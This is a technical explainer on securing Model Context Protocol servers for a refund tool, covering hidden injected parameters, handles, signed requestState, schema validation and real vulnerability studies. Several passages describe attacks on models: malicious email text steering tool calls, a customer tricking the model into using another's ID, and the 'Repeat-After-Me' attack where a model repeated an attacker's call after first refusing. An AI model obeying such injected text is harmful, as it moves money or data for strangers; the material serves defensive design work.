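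A server can mark an argument only if it is text, an integer or a true-or-false value, and only if it is at a fixed place in the schema, outside lists, `$ref` and conditional parts such as `then`. If one mark breaks these rules, a client that uses HTTP must drop the whole tool from its list. A stdio client may ignore the marks, so a faulty tool could work on a developer's laptop but disappear from the client's list once the team moves the server online.

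Header values can contain only a limited set of characters, so if the team marked `reason` and a customer wrote in Japanese, the client would have to encode the text in Base64, between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. The encoding doesn't make the text secret. The specification advises against marking passwords, keys, tokens or personal data, because intermediaries can read the headers. An intermediary that has decrypted the connection could read the body too, but proxies and monitoring tools often log headers but not bodies, so a marked argument is more likely to be logged.

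The compulsory headers can also reveal personal information. MCP servers offer documents and other data, known as resources, alongside tools. When a client reads a resource, `Mcp-Name` must contain its full address, so a path that ends in `anna-schmidt/complaint.pdf` would put a customer's name in the header.

### Which part of a result reaches the model

A result can hold data in `content` (mostly text), `structuredContent` (JSON for programs to process) and its own `_meta` block. The refund tool might return the sentence "Refunded €18.50 on order A-1842" in `content`, and a refund number, the amount and the customer's email address in `structuredContent`.

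The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a tool with structured results also include the same JSON as text, but it doesn't specify which field the model should receive. In one of its examples, the text is a sentence with the names and email addresses of two users, and the structured version also has their ID numbers. A server can label an item in `content` as meant for the user, the model or both, but the label is only information for the host.

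*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey last updated in June 2026, reports how open-source hosts handle the two fields. It is based on a reading of the relevant source code of 18 projects, and it counts one of them, Microsoft's Agent Framework, twice because its Python and .NET versions differ.

| What the model receives when both fields are filled | Hosts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | Cline, Gemini CLI, Zed |
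| Structured data only | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 5 | OpenCode, Hermes Agent |

With the refund tool, the model in Zed would get the sentence, while the model in VS Code would get the customer's email address. The survey predates the current revision of the protocol. Some hosts also have a second way of passing tool results to the model. Goose, for instance, gives its model the text in conversation but prefers structured data when the model works by writing code.

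Closed-source hosts are harder to check. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum, in *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, found that ChatGPT's model appeared to use only `structuredContent`, although the documentation he quoted mentioned both fields. This result comes from one person's test and may no longer hold.

Nine of the 19 hosts in the survey pass structured data to the model even when there is text, so a server's developer can't keep the email address from the model by moving it to `structuredContent`. These hosts don't follow the simpler rule described in a preview build of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, under which the model receives structured data only when the text is empty.

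The result's `_meta` block is a better place for data the model shouldn't see, but it isn't safe either. The preview guide lists it as hidden from the model, and OpenAI's release notes (2026) describe it as hidden data that ChatGPT passes to interactive widgets. But the guide also warns that some hosts include more of a result than the specification requires. According to the survey, OpenCode turns the whole result into text for the model, presumably including `_meta`. A password or an access key shouldn't be in any of the three.

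### Interfaces that call tools themselves

The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart. The host displays the page inside the conversation, in a frame isolated from the rest of the application. These pages can call tools that the host withholds from the model. In the published version of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, the developer sets a tool's `visibility` to `["app"]` so that only the page can use it. One example tool changes the quantity of an item in a shopping cart when the user clicks. Another fetches new data every two seconds without a request from the model.

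For large refunds, the payments team could have the model call a tool that opens a page showing the order and the amount. A button on that page would call a second tool, `confirm_refund`. Malicious text in a customer's email couldn't cause the model to call `confirm_refund`, because that tool wouldn't be available to the model.

The host has to enforce this separation, because the server still sends the client the definition of `confirm_refund` along with its visibility label. The host must remove that definition before it gives the tool list to the model. According to *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, the documentation for the third-party library nanohub-mcp, hosts do this and also refuse a page's calls to any tool without the "app" label. A host that doesn't support the extension might ignore the label and offer `confirm_refund` to the model.

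Developers should set the label explicitly, because descriptions of the default differ. In Model Context Protocol's *Class McpUiToolVisibility*, from the official C# library, a tool without a label is open to both the model and the page. In FastMCP's documentation, it is open only to the model. If the first description applies, a page could call every unlabelled tool on the payments server.

The page can also pass information to the model, either by adding text to its context or by sending a message in the role of the user. The server's developers wrote the page, so the model may receive their words as if the support worker had typed them. The preview guide advises developers to write a result's text for the model, because the user will be looking at the page instead. Its sample text tells the model not to describe a chart that is already on screen. Because such instructions can be harmless,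 hidden instructions to the model are not in themselves a sign of an attack.

### What an approval dialog shows

The host decides how to design the approval dialog. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, so that the user can catch accidental or malicious data leaks before they happen.

The mistakes the support worker can catch depend on how much detail the dialog shows. If it gives only the tool's name, a refund of €18.50 looks the same as one of €1,850. A summary such as "Refund order A-1842" identifies the order but omits the amount, and its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. The full arguments include both, but in the server's format. The correct value for the mug is `amount_cents: 1850`, which a hurried reader could mistake for €1,850.

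OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT describe when the permission dialog appears, but not what it contains. Users can have connected apps ask for permission every time, before any change, or only before important changes. People with personal accounts can set this for all apps or for each one, and administrators control the defaults for business customers. If apps ask only before important changes, a call that ChatGPT doesn't class as important runs without a dialog, so the user sees none of its arguments in advance.

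A dialog that lists every argument still shows only what the model wrote, so it omits the `staff_id` that the server will inject, the default that sends the customer an email, and the ticket number in `_meta`. The server can show the user some of these details through an elicitation, such as "Refund €18.50 to the card ending in 4417 and email the customer?" The host couldn't have written that question, because the card number is in the server's records. The host also can't check what the server does after the user answers, so the support worker relies on the payments team to have described the refund correctly.

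## Why are some parameters hidden on purpose?

Suppose the shop puts the refund assistant on its website for logged-in customers. The payments team reuses its first draft, in which the model supplies `customer_id`, and adds a check that the order belongs to that customer. A customer types, "My customer number is C-7310 and I'd like a refund on order A-1907." Both numbers belong to another customer. The model can't verify them, so it copies them into the call, and the check passes because the order does belong to C-7310.

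The money returns to the other customer's card, so the stranger gains little. A stranger could gain more from the same mistake in a tool that shows addresses or issues store credit. A careful prompt might make the model less likely to accept a stranger's claim, but the server would still depend on the model's judgement.

The team can remove that dependence by making `customer_id` an injected parameter, which the server fills in from the customer's login. The input schema then has no field for it. The customer can still convince the model that she is C-7310, but the model can't pass that number to the tool. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, uses a user ID as its example in a guide to hiding arguments from the model.

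### How the server fills in the value

FastMCP's *Dependency Injection* includes an expense tool that reads the user's ID from the login token. The refund tool can follow the same pattern:

```python
@mcp.tool
async def refund_order(
    order_id: str,
    amount_cents: Annotated[int, Field(ge=1, le=10_000)],
    reason: str = "",
    customer_id: str = TokenClaim("sub"),
) -> str:
    """Refund all or part of an order placed by the signed-in customer.

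    The server identifies the customer from the login and cannot refund
    anyone else's orders. It also emails the customer a receipt.

    Args:
        order_id: Order number, e.g. A-1842.
        amount_cents: Amount in euro cents, e.g. 1850 for €18.50.
    """
    order = await orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer_id:
        raise ToolError("The signed-in customer has no such order")
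    if amount_cents > order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents:
        raise ToolError("Refund exceeds the amount still refundable")
    await processor.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents)
    await mailer.send_receipt(customer_id, amount_cents)
    return f"Refunded {amount_cents} cents on order {order_id}"
```

A token is a credential that the login system issues, and a claim is one piece of information in it. The `sub` claim usually identifies the user, although Microsoft's Azure login keeps the user's ID in `oid`. The code assumes the shop's login system puts the customer number in `sub`.

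When the server starts, FastMCP looks for parameters that it should fill itself, which it recognises by the type `Context` or a special default value such as `TokenClaim("sub")`. According to the reference page for FastMCP's dependency module, the library then wraps the function in a second one without these parameters and generates the schema from the wrapper. The published definition therefore lists `order_id`, `amount_cents` and `reason`.

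When a call arrives, FastMCP discards any value the caller sent under an injected name, reads the claim from the token, and runs the original function with that claim and the caller's other arguments. If the token or its `sub` claim is missing, the library raises an error, so the refund can't go ahead with an empty customer number.

The comparison with `order.customer_id` is as important as the injection because the model still chooses the order, and without that check it could refund any order in the database. The error message is the same whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, because different messages would let a stranger find out which order numbers are real.

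Developers also inject values for convenience. A tool may need an open database connection or a configuration object, which a model couldn't write as JSON.

### The same idea in other frameworks

The main Python frameworks all support injected parameters, with different notation:

| Framework | How the developer marks the parameter | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP | The type `Context`, or a default such as `Depends(...)` or `TokenClaim(...)` | The current request, or a function the developer wrote |
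| FastMCP, older form | Its name in the decorator's `exclude_args` list | The parameter's default, or code inside the function |
| LangChain | The annotation `InjectedToolArg`, or a parameter `runtime` of type `ToolRuntime` | The application that runs the agent |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A first parameter of type `RunContextWrapper` | The `context` object passed in when the run starts |
| Pydantic AI | A first parameter of type `RunContext` | The `deps` object passed in when the run starts |

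FastMCP's older option, `exclude_args`, removed arguments from the schema. The developer had to give each excluded argument a default because the model would no longer supply a value. FastMCP has recommended `Depends()` instead since version 2.14.0, and `exclude_args` no longer appears in its list of decorator arguments.

LangChain has two forms. LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* covers single arguments, which the library leaves out of the schema and adds when the tool runs. With the other form, described in LangChain's *ToolRuntime*, the function receives one object that holds the agent's current state, the ID of the tool call and the context that the application supplied. The parameter must have both the right name and the right type. (A sample in the LangChain reference names the parameter `runtime` but then reads from `tool_runtime`, so it fails if copied unchanged.)

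In LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Pydantic AI, a tool is usually a function inside the host application. The application has already identified the logged-in user and passes that information along when it starts the agent. A FastMCP server may belong to another company and receives only what is in the request. If a LangChain agent calls the payments team's remote server, the customer number in LangChain's runtime context stays in the host unless the host's code sends it. If the code does send it, the server has to verify it.

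A hidden parameter is left out of the schema the model sees, but a tool can still reveal its value in the result. FastMCP's expense example returns the user's ID along with the status. This does little harm because the model can't use the ID to act for someone else, but returning an injected password would be more harmful. A tutorial on DEV Community, a site for programmers' articles, claims that the model can't read, change or even know about a user ID in LangChain's runtime context, which is true only of the schema.

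### When an injected value is safe

Leaving a parameter out of the schema achieves little if an attacker can influence its value some other way. The value should come from something the server has verified, such as a token whose signature it has checked. `Depends()` accepts any function, including one that reads an unverified source. Since version 4.0, these functions can also read the call's other arguments. In FastMCP's example of this feature, the function behind a hidden `account` parameter loads the account that matches a visible `user_id`. The model supplies `user_id`, so it still determines whose account the server loads.

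Request metadata has the same weakness. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai, describes a request whose `_meta` block contains `{"tenant": "admin", "authenticated": true}`. A server that injected `tenant` from this block would give any caller administrator access, even though the parameter would look safe in the function's signature.

The server also has to stop callers from replacing the value, as FastMCP does.

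Finally, the tool's description should explain what the hidden value does. According to the docstring above, the server identifies the customer from the login, so the model has no reason to ask for a customer number. AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for AI applications, lets a developer write the description as a function of the injected context, so it could read "Refund an order placed by Anna Schmidt". An MCP server can do something similar in a personalised tool list, which it must then mark as private. Including the customer's name in a description sends it to the company that runs the model.

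A login can't supply every value. On the support desk, it identifies the support worker, not the customer, so the server should still look up the customer in the order record.

### What hiding costs

The model can't reason about an input it can't see. Suppose Anna placed an order from her husband's account and asks the assistant to refund it from her own. The server responds that the signed-in customer has no such order. With the docstring above, the model can suggest that she try the other account. With a vague description and an error such as "invalid order", it might try variations of the order number or tell her that the order doesn't exist.

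The approval dialog also leaves out injected values, so if Anna's husband is still logged in on the family tablet, she may not notice that the receipt will go to him.

Hidden values also make mistakes harder to investigate. If a refund goes through under the wrong customer number, for example, only the server's log shows the error, and that log may belong to another company.

An injected value is also fixed for the whole request. That suits an identity, because the logged-in user shouldn't change based on what the model writes. It works poorly for a shopping cart or a half-finished return, because a user may have several at once and the model has to choose between them.

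### Why MCP stopped hiding session state

Until the 2026-07-28 revision, MCP servers could keep such work in a session. The server issued an ID, the client returned it in the `Mcp-Session-Id` HTTP header, and the server stored data under it. The model saw neither the ID nor the data. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the previous revision required an opening handshake but let each server's developer decide whether to issue a session ID.

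*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), which proposes removing sessions, argues that a server's developer could never know what a session covered. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude's website had done the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. The same server might therefore lose a customer's cart between two calls in one application and share it between unrelated conversations in another. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a worse result, in which two conversations share state on a server and instructions from one influence the other.

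A session also holds only one of each resource, such as a cart or a browser. Alexander gives the example of an agent that sends several subagents to research products. The subagents should all add to the same cart, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, and if each has its own session, they fill separate carts.

The current revision removes sessions and recommends handles. A handle is an identifier that the server issues for stored state and expects back as an ordinary argument. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `start_return` for customers who want to send back several items. Its result might look like this:

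```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Started return ret_mK3vQ9xTz0LrB7uYc2HdWg for order A-1842. It expires after 24 hours without changes."
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "return_id": "ret_mK3vQ9xTz0LrB7uYc2HdWg"
  }
}
```

The model then includes `return_id` in its calls to `add_return_item` and `submit_return`. If the customer is also returning a lamp from another order, the model starts a second return and keeps the two separate. The handle is in both the text and the structured data because some hosts give the model only one of them.

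The maintainers report in the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this pattern is often more powerful than hidden session state, though they rely on experience and give no measurements. The model can combine handles from different tools, reason about them and pass them from one step to the next. Handles also survive a restart in any application that saves its chats, because they appear in the conversation. Alexander states that current models carry identifiers reliably, but also cites no test.

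Handles also make the links between tools visible. Under the old rules, a database server could leave its `query` tool off the list until the model had called `connect_database`. The new revision forbids that, so the server lists `query` from the start with a `connection_id` argument, and the model can see from the schema that it has to connect first. Because tool lists no longer depend on the session, a host with many subagents can also fetch each server's list once and store it, instead of fetching it again for every subagent.

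Alexander's proposal includes a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers. Ninety per cent did not use session IDs in their own code, and another 6.3 per cent had only standard set-up code. 2.5 per cent stored application data under a session ID. That last figure understates how many servers relied on hidden state, because many local servers keep data in memory for as long as their process runs, without any session ID. Alexander describes these as the most common stateful servers. The proposal advises them to switch to handles too, but nothing forces them to.

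The change also has drawbacks. The model may copy a handle wrongly, or the host may drop the handle when it summarises a long conversation, leaving the model unable to reach the customer's return on the server. A tool that lists open returns would let the model find it again. If a return has expired, the server should report that in the error so the model can start a new one. The expiry rule belongs in the tool's description, since the model doesn't see the server's documentation.

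### Binding a handle to its owner

Session IDs travelled in headers, but handles end up in chat logs, prompts to subagents and messages between colleagues. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the resulting attack, in which an attacker obtains or guesses a handle issued to another user and the server accepts it without checking who it belongs to. If `submit_return` worked this way, anyone who saw the handle in a screenshot of Anna's chat could submit her return.

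The problem existed before handles did. According to Alexander, the official Python library looked up sessions by ID without checking that the request came from the user who had opened the session, so a stolen session ID worked for any other logged-in user.

A long random handle is impractical to guess. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits when a server has no login and the handle is the only protection. Each character of URL-safe Base64 carries 6 bits, so this takes 22 characters, the length used in the example above. If a million returns are open and an attacker makes a billion guesses a second for a year, the chance of hitting even one is about 1 in 10¹⁶. The sample handle in the proposal, `bsk_a1b2c3`, is only an illustration. If the six characters after the prefix are hexadecimal digits, there are fewer than 17 million possibilities, and the same attacker could try them all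 in a fraction of a second.

Randomness doesn't help once someone has copied the handle, so a server with logins should also bind each handle to its owner. Model Context Protocol suggests storing the state under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. An injected parameter can supply that half of the key:

```python
@mcp.tool
async def submit_return(
    return_id: str,
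    customer_id: str = TokenClaim("sub"),
) -> str:
    """Submit a return that the signed-in customer started."""
    draft = await returns.get((customer_id, return_id))
    if draft is None:
        raise ToolError("No such return, or it has expired. Call start_return.")
    ...
```

The model chooses which return to submit, but only from the logged-in customer's returns. If an attacker sends Anna's handle, the server looks under the attacker's own customer number and finds nothing. An attacker might also hide the handle of their own return in an email to make Anna's assistant add her items to it, but the server wouldn't find that handle under Anna's number. The code uses a pair of values as the key because joining them with a colon could produce the same key for two different pairs if customer numbers can contain colons.

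FastMCP's built-in `get_session` function stores data under the user and a session ID together, and it rejects an ID that was never issued or that belongs to another user. The caller gets the same error in both cases, and the exact reason goes only to the server's debug log. Developers who want a single hidden store for each user can inject a `UserSession`, so the model has no ID to pass.

Binding a handle to a single user can be too strict. Alexander claims that one advantage of handles is that a user can pass work to a colleague, but a server that accepts a handle only from its creator would prevent this. On the support desk, the payments team could let any authorised worker open a return. The server would still check the login on every call, but against a list of permitted people.

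Binding doesn't prevent mix-ups. If a support worker has returns open for two customers, both handles are valid for her, and the model might submit the wrong one. The approval dialog doesn't help much because she won't recognise `ret_mK3vQ9xTz0LrB7uYc2HdWg`. The team could add `order_id` as a second argument to `submit_return` and have the server reject the call if the order and the return don't match. The dialog would then also show the order number, which she can recognise.

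### State that the client carries

A server that pauses a call for confirmation has to keep track of information that the model doesn't need. Suppose the server asks Anna to confirm her refund of €18.50. Her answer may reach a different machine in the payments team's data centre, which has no record of the first request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the first machine can store whatever the second will need in the `requestState` string. The client must return the string unchanged with Anna's answer and must not try to read it.

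Anyone can write a client, so the specification requires servers to treat `requestState` as input that an attacker controls. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that deletes files. The server's string records that the operation is at step 1 and lists three files. The attacker changes the step to 2 and the target to a system file. The server then resumes past the confirmation step and deletes a file that nobody approved for deletion.

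Plain Base64, as in the earlier `requestState` example, would permit this. The specification's page on these requests instead uses the placeholder "AEAD-protected blob".

Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) makes a string unreadable and reveals any change to it. HMAC, a simpler method, also detects changes but leaves the string readable. The server uses a secret key *k* to compute a short tag *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m*, then sends the message and tag to the client. When the client returns them, the server computes the tag again and rejects the request if the two tags differ. An attacker who changes the message can't compute a matching tag without the key. Every server that may receive the returned message needs the same key.

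The specification requires this protection whenever the state affects authorisation, access to data or business logic. Servers may omit it only if tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail.

A valid tag proves that the server wrote the string at some point, but not that the string belongs to the present request. The refund server should therefore put more into the protected message:

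```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "customer_id": "C-5521",
  "request": "tools/call refund_order",
  "arguments_sha256": "DIGEST_OF_ARGUMENTS",
  "expires": 1791374700,
  "refund_attempt": "RANDOM_ID"
}
```

The order number and the amount are missing because the client sends the original arguments again with the answer. The digest, a short fingerprint computed from those arguments, ties the string to them. The server should put the arguments into a standard order before computing it, since a client could write the same JSON fields in a different sequence. Each part of the message stops a different kind of misuse:

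| Misuse | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| The client edits the string | The HMAC tag no longer matches |
| Another customer sends Anna's string | `customer_id` differs from the login |
| The client attaches the string for €18.50 to a refund of €95 | The digest of the arguments differs |
| The client sends the string a week later | `expires` has passed |
| The client sends the same request twice | The server has already recorded `refund_attempt` |

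The last check needs storage on the server. A string that is valid for five minutes is valid for every copy of the request that arrives in that time, so the specification requires servers to enforce single use where an operation needs it. If the payments server saves each attempt's ID with its result, it can answer a repeated request with "Refunded €18.50" without moving any money. This also solves part of the earlier problem of requests repeated after a broken connection, but if the host starts over from the first call, the server creates a new attempt and Anna sees the question again.

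Zavodchik and colleagues, whose employer sells protection for such servers, complained before the final release that the specification left the implementation to individual developers. The final text gives HMAC and AEAD as examples and lists what to include, but it still doesn't prescribe a format. Körbächer advises developers to use an established format instead of inventing their own cryptography. He also warns against loading the string with a language's built-in object format before checking it, because a crafted string could run code on the server. Python's `pickle` is one such format.

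Körbächer adds that a host's general-purpose code may copy `requestState` into logs or conversation records, even though the model has no use for it. If the string contains anything private, the server should encrypt it or keep the data in its own database and send only a reference. That reference acts as a handle hidden from the model, and it needs the same binding to its owner.

Even a perfectly protected string doesn't prove that Anna agreed to anything. Her answer arrives in `inputResponses`, which the client also writes, so a hostile client could fill in "accept" without showing her the question. The confirmation protects her from a model's mistake as long as she uses an honest host. To protect itself from a dishonest caller, the shop must still check the order's owner and the refundable amount, whatever the answer is.

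## What happens when a caller ignores the published schema?

A script that calls the payments server directly can skip fetching the tool list and send arguments that aren't in the input schema. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from the security-testing software company PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API that any program can call and that can have the same faults as any other API.

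Such a script can't reach a server that runs as a local process on the user's laptop, but an attacker may still reach it through the model. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes out a tool call and asks the model to repeat the text. The host can't distinguish repeated text from a call the model chose to make, so it runs the tool with the attacker's arguments. The researchers reproduced the attack in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

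The published transcript uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two dummy tools. The model refused at first, produced the call when asked again, and then refused once more after the tool had run. A stronger model might keep refusing for longer, but the server can't depend on that, because the arguments could come from any model, or from something other than a model.

### Why a validator accepts extra arguments

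JSON Schema is open by default. The `properties` keyword sets rules for the names it lists and has no effect on other names, so that programs can add fields without breaking older schemas. The `refund_order` schema from the start therefore accepts these arguments, although it doesn't mention `skip_limit`:

```json
{
  "order_id": "A-1842",
  "amount_cents": 12000,
  "skip_limit": true
}
```

If the team adds `"additionalProperties": false` to the refund tool's schema, a validator rejects parameters the schema doesn't declare. The keyword covers only the object in which it appears. If the tool also took a list of items, each with a product number and a quantity, the item schema would need its own `"additionalProperties": false`.

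A closed schema protects the server only if the server checks calls against it. A check in the client is useful for catching a model's mistakes, but a script that calls the server directly never runs the client's code. When an undeclared argument arrives, the server can treat it in one of three ways:

| Treatment | Effect on the €120 refund above | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the call | No refund, and an error that names `skip_limit` | Calls from hosts with an outdated definition fail |
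| Drop the argument | The €100 limit applies as usual | A misspelt or outdated argument disappears without notice |
| Forward the argument | The function may skip the limit | Callers can set any parameter whose name they know |

Dropping an unrecognised parameter is safe for `skip_limit`, but it can mislead an honest caller. Suppose the team has removed the refund tool's `notify_customer` option. A host with the old definition sends `notify_customer: false`, the server drops it, and the customer gets an email anyway. The model then tells the support worker that no email went out. If the server had returned an error, the host could have fetched the new definition. Rejecting the call is better for a tool that moves money, but a search tool can probably drop unrecognised parameters without much harm.

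### What the libraries do

The official Python library checks arguments with Pydantic, which ignores unknown fields by default. The library should therefore drop an argument such as `skip_limit` if the function doesn't declare it. A client can't learn this from the tool's definition. For example, the sample schema in Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies* has one property and no `additionalProperties` line.

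FastMCP probably rejects a call that includes an undeclared argument. According to its reference page, FastMCP prepares each function for Pydantic's `TypeAdapter`, which checks arguments much as Python checks a function call, and Python treats an unexpected name as an error. FastMCP's strict mode rejects undeclared arguments only if the schema forbids them. The library also doesn't register functions that use `**kwargs`, Python's notation for accepting any other named arguments, because it can't generate a complete schema for them.

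In TypeScript, what happens to unknown fields depends on which Zod schema the developer chooses. An ordinary `z.object()` removes them from its output, `z.strictObject()` rejects them, and `z.looseObject()` keeps them. Removal protects the function only if it uses Zod's output, because the original request still contains the extra fields.

Defaults can change between versions, so a team should include a test that sends one undeclared argument and checks the response.

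Like FastMCP, the official library stops a caller from replacing an injected value. According to Model Context Protocol, the server ignores anything a client sends for a parameter marked with `Resolve`. FastMCP's filter also applies when one hidden value depends on another, so a caller can't change the result by sending a fake intermediate value. A team that still uses FastMCP's older `exclude_args` option should test whether callers can set the excluded argument.

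### How a removed argument can still work

Suppose the payments team notices that the generated schema offers `skip_limit` to the model. Nobody wants to change the function just before the holidays, so a programmer writes a definition by hand that lists only `order_id`, `amount_cents` and `reason`. The function still has its old parameter:

```python
async def refund_order(
    order_id, amount_cents, customer_id,
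    reason="", skip_limit=False,
):
    ...

async def handle_call(name, arguments, customer_id):
    validate(arguments, SCHEMAS[name])
    values = {"customer_id": customer_id, **arguments}
    return await FUNCTIONS[name](**values)
```

The second function is a dispatcher, the code that receives a call and passes it to the right tool. When the €120 request arrives, `validate` accepts it because the handwritten schema is open. `**values` then passes each value to the parameter of the same name, so `skip_limit` becomes true and the function skips the manager's approval. The log records an ordinary successful refund. Tests that use only the three published arguments pass because `skip_limit` defaults to false.

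The line that builds `values` has another fault. When two arguments share a name, Python keeps the later value. The caller's arguments come after the verified `customer_id`, so a caller who includes a `customer_id` replaces the one from the login. The function then compares the order with the wrong customer. Putting the verified `customer_id` last fixes this, but the caller can still set `skip_limit`.

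A caller may already know the name, because the earlier generated schema listed `skip_limit` and every client that fetched the tools before the change received it. A host with a stored copy might still pass the old definition to a model, which could then use the option because the definition lists it.

The most reliable repair is to delete the parameter. If the team's tests need to bypass the limit, they can call an internal function that the server never offers as a tool. The dispatcher should also pass on only the arguments that the team has chosen to accept:

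```python
class RefundInput(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")

    order_id: str
    amount_cents: int = Field(ge=1)
    reason: str = ""

async def handle_refund(arguments, customer_id):
    data = RefundInput.model_validate(arguments)
    return await refund_order(
        order_id=data.order_id,
        amount_cents=data.amount_cents,
        reason=data.reason,
        customer_id=customer_id,
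    )
```

With `extra="forbid"`, Pydantic rejects unknown arguments and also writes `"additionalProperties": false` into the schema it generates. If the team publishes that schema, the schema and the check come from the same class. The explicit list in the last step protects against future edits. If a colleague later adds a `currency` parameter to `refund_order`, callers can't set it until somebody also adds it to `RefundInput` and `handle_refund`.

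### Mass assignment in web applications

This fault is similar to mass assignment in web applications, where a framework copies every field of a submitted form into a database record. A user who adds a field such as `is_admin` can then change something the form never displayed. In March 2012, the programmer Egor Homakov used this kind of flaw on GitHub to add his own key to the Ruby on Rails account, which let him change the web framework's code. Rails later required developers to list the fields a request may set, much as `RefundInput` does.

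In the refund dispatcher, the extra value reaches a function parameter and lasts for one call. A tool that writes to a database can have the original form of the problem, and the effects persist. Suppose the shop's `update_order` tool takes a `changes` object, and the server copies every field of it into the order. A caller could raise `paid_cents` and then request a larger refund. Closing the top level of the schema wouldn't prevent this, because `changes` is a declared argument. The schema for `changes` also has to list the permitted fields and reject any others, and the server has to enforce those rules.

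### Tools that are missing from the list

The same mistake can affect whole tools. A server may omit a tool from its `tools/list` response for some users but still run it when one of them calls it by name with `tools/call`. PortSwigger gives this as an example of a fault specific to the protocol.

A published server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, let clients run tools it had hidden from them. According to Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes*, an entry in a vulnerability database, the server's documentation presented three settings as access controls. One limited clients to read-only tools, another excluded destructive tools, and `ALLOWED_TOOLS` named the permitted tools one by one. The server applied these settings when it listed its tools but not when it ran one. An operator could have switched on the read-only setting and seen only harmless tools in the list,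 while anyone who knew the destructive tools' names could still run them. The entry gives the fault a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and version 3.6.0 of the server fixes it.

Fluid Attacks' *Authentication mechanism absence or evasion In mcp-server-kubernetes* notes that a misconfigured agent could cause the same damage as an attacker. For instance, an agent might have a tool's name from an old list or public documentation.

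The server should use the same check to decide which tools to list for a user and which of that user's calls to run. If a function called `may_use(user, tool)` filters the list, the call handler should run it before doing anything else. FastMCP does this for tools that a developer disables, which neither appear in the list nor run when called.

The `confirm_refund` tool from the earlier example is labeled for the host to offer only to the interactive page, but a script can call it without any page. Before paying, the server should check that a refund is waiting for this customer's confirmation and that the order and amount match.

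### When a declared argument has a harmful value

A call can follow the schema exactly and still be dangerous. The `reason` field accepts any text, and the risk depends on what the server does with it. Security researchers call the dangerous destination, such as a shell command or a file operation, a sink. A taint-style vulnerability exists when a value from an untrusted caller reaches a sink without an adequate check. Suppose the payments team adds optional arguments for a receipt file and for the web address of a photo of the damage:

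| Where the value goes | What can go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command that converts the receipt | Part of the file name runs as a command | Start the program directly with a list of arguments, without a shell |
| A file path | The path leads out of the receipts folder | Resolve the full path, including links, then check that it is still inside the folder |
| A database query | Text from the caller changes the query | Send the query and its values separately |
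| A request for the photo | The server contacts a machine inside the company | Allow only approved hosts, and check again after redirects |
| A log entry | A line break creates a false entry | Encode line breaks, or store each entry as structured data |
| A web page that shows refunds | The browser treats the text as code | Escape the text for the page |

A schema pattern can rule out some values early, but it can't determine where a link on the server's disk leads or whether a web address points to an internal machine. The server has to check these when it uses the value.

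### What researchers found in real servers

Three studies from 2026 searched for these faults at scale. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues) analysed source code and then tried to exploit the tools through an agent. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla) tested servers on the public internet. Ananto and colleagues ran open-source servers in their own laboratory and called the tools directly.

| | Sun and colleagues | Padilla | Ananto and colleagues |
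|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 39,884 GitHub repositories | 414 internet-facing servers | 273 open-source servers |
| Faults sought | Command injection, path traversal, server-side request forgery | Nine categories, including weak authentication | Breaches of what a tool's description implies, using 74 checks |
| Findings after confirmation | 106 | 68 | 253 |

The totals can't show which group of servers is safest, because the studies looked for different faults and had different standards of proof.

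Sun and colleagues started with 47,647 repositories and kept the servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Their software traced the paths by which a tool's arguments could reach any of 367 sensitive functions, and matched each path to a particular tool. A language model then wrote requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value. Code inside the server recorded whether the value arrived, and the system revised the request for the next round. The researchers counted a fault only when the harmful operation had an observable effect. Sixty-seven of the 106 faults have received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities.

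One affected tool, in a server called lanhu-mcp, takes a web address that contains a project number. The schema declares the address as text. The server extracted this part of the address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number, so other text there could lead to files elsewhere on the disk. Converting the value to an integer first would have prevented this.

The agents often altered harmful values before sending them, for example by restoring a normal project number. This blocked some attempts only temporarily, and one attack took eight rounds to succeed. In a separate experiment on 130 servers with known faults, changing the agent's model made little difference when GPT-5.4-mini was the attacker. The attack succeeded on 83 to 88 servers with each of five agent models.

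The study reports that the software raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged clean, and missed 10 of 130 faulty ones. But 67 of the faulty servers were included because the same software had already found them. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16 per cent.

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their own sample, where it confirmed 11 exploits. Four were in tools meant to run code or commands, which Sun and colleagues' rules exclude, so the absence of false alarms may not carry over to other samples. The 106 faults are also a minimum for the repositories searched, since the software covers only three kinds of weakness and can't confirm a fault in a server it can't start.

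### Servers on the public internet

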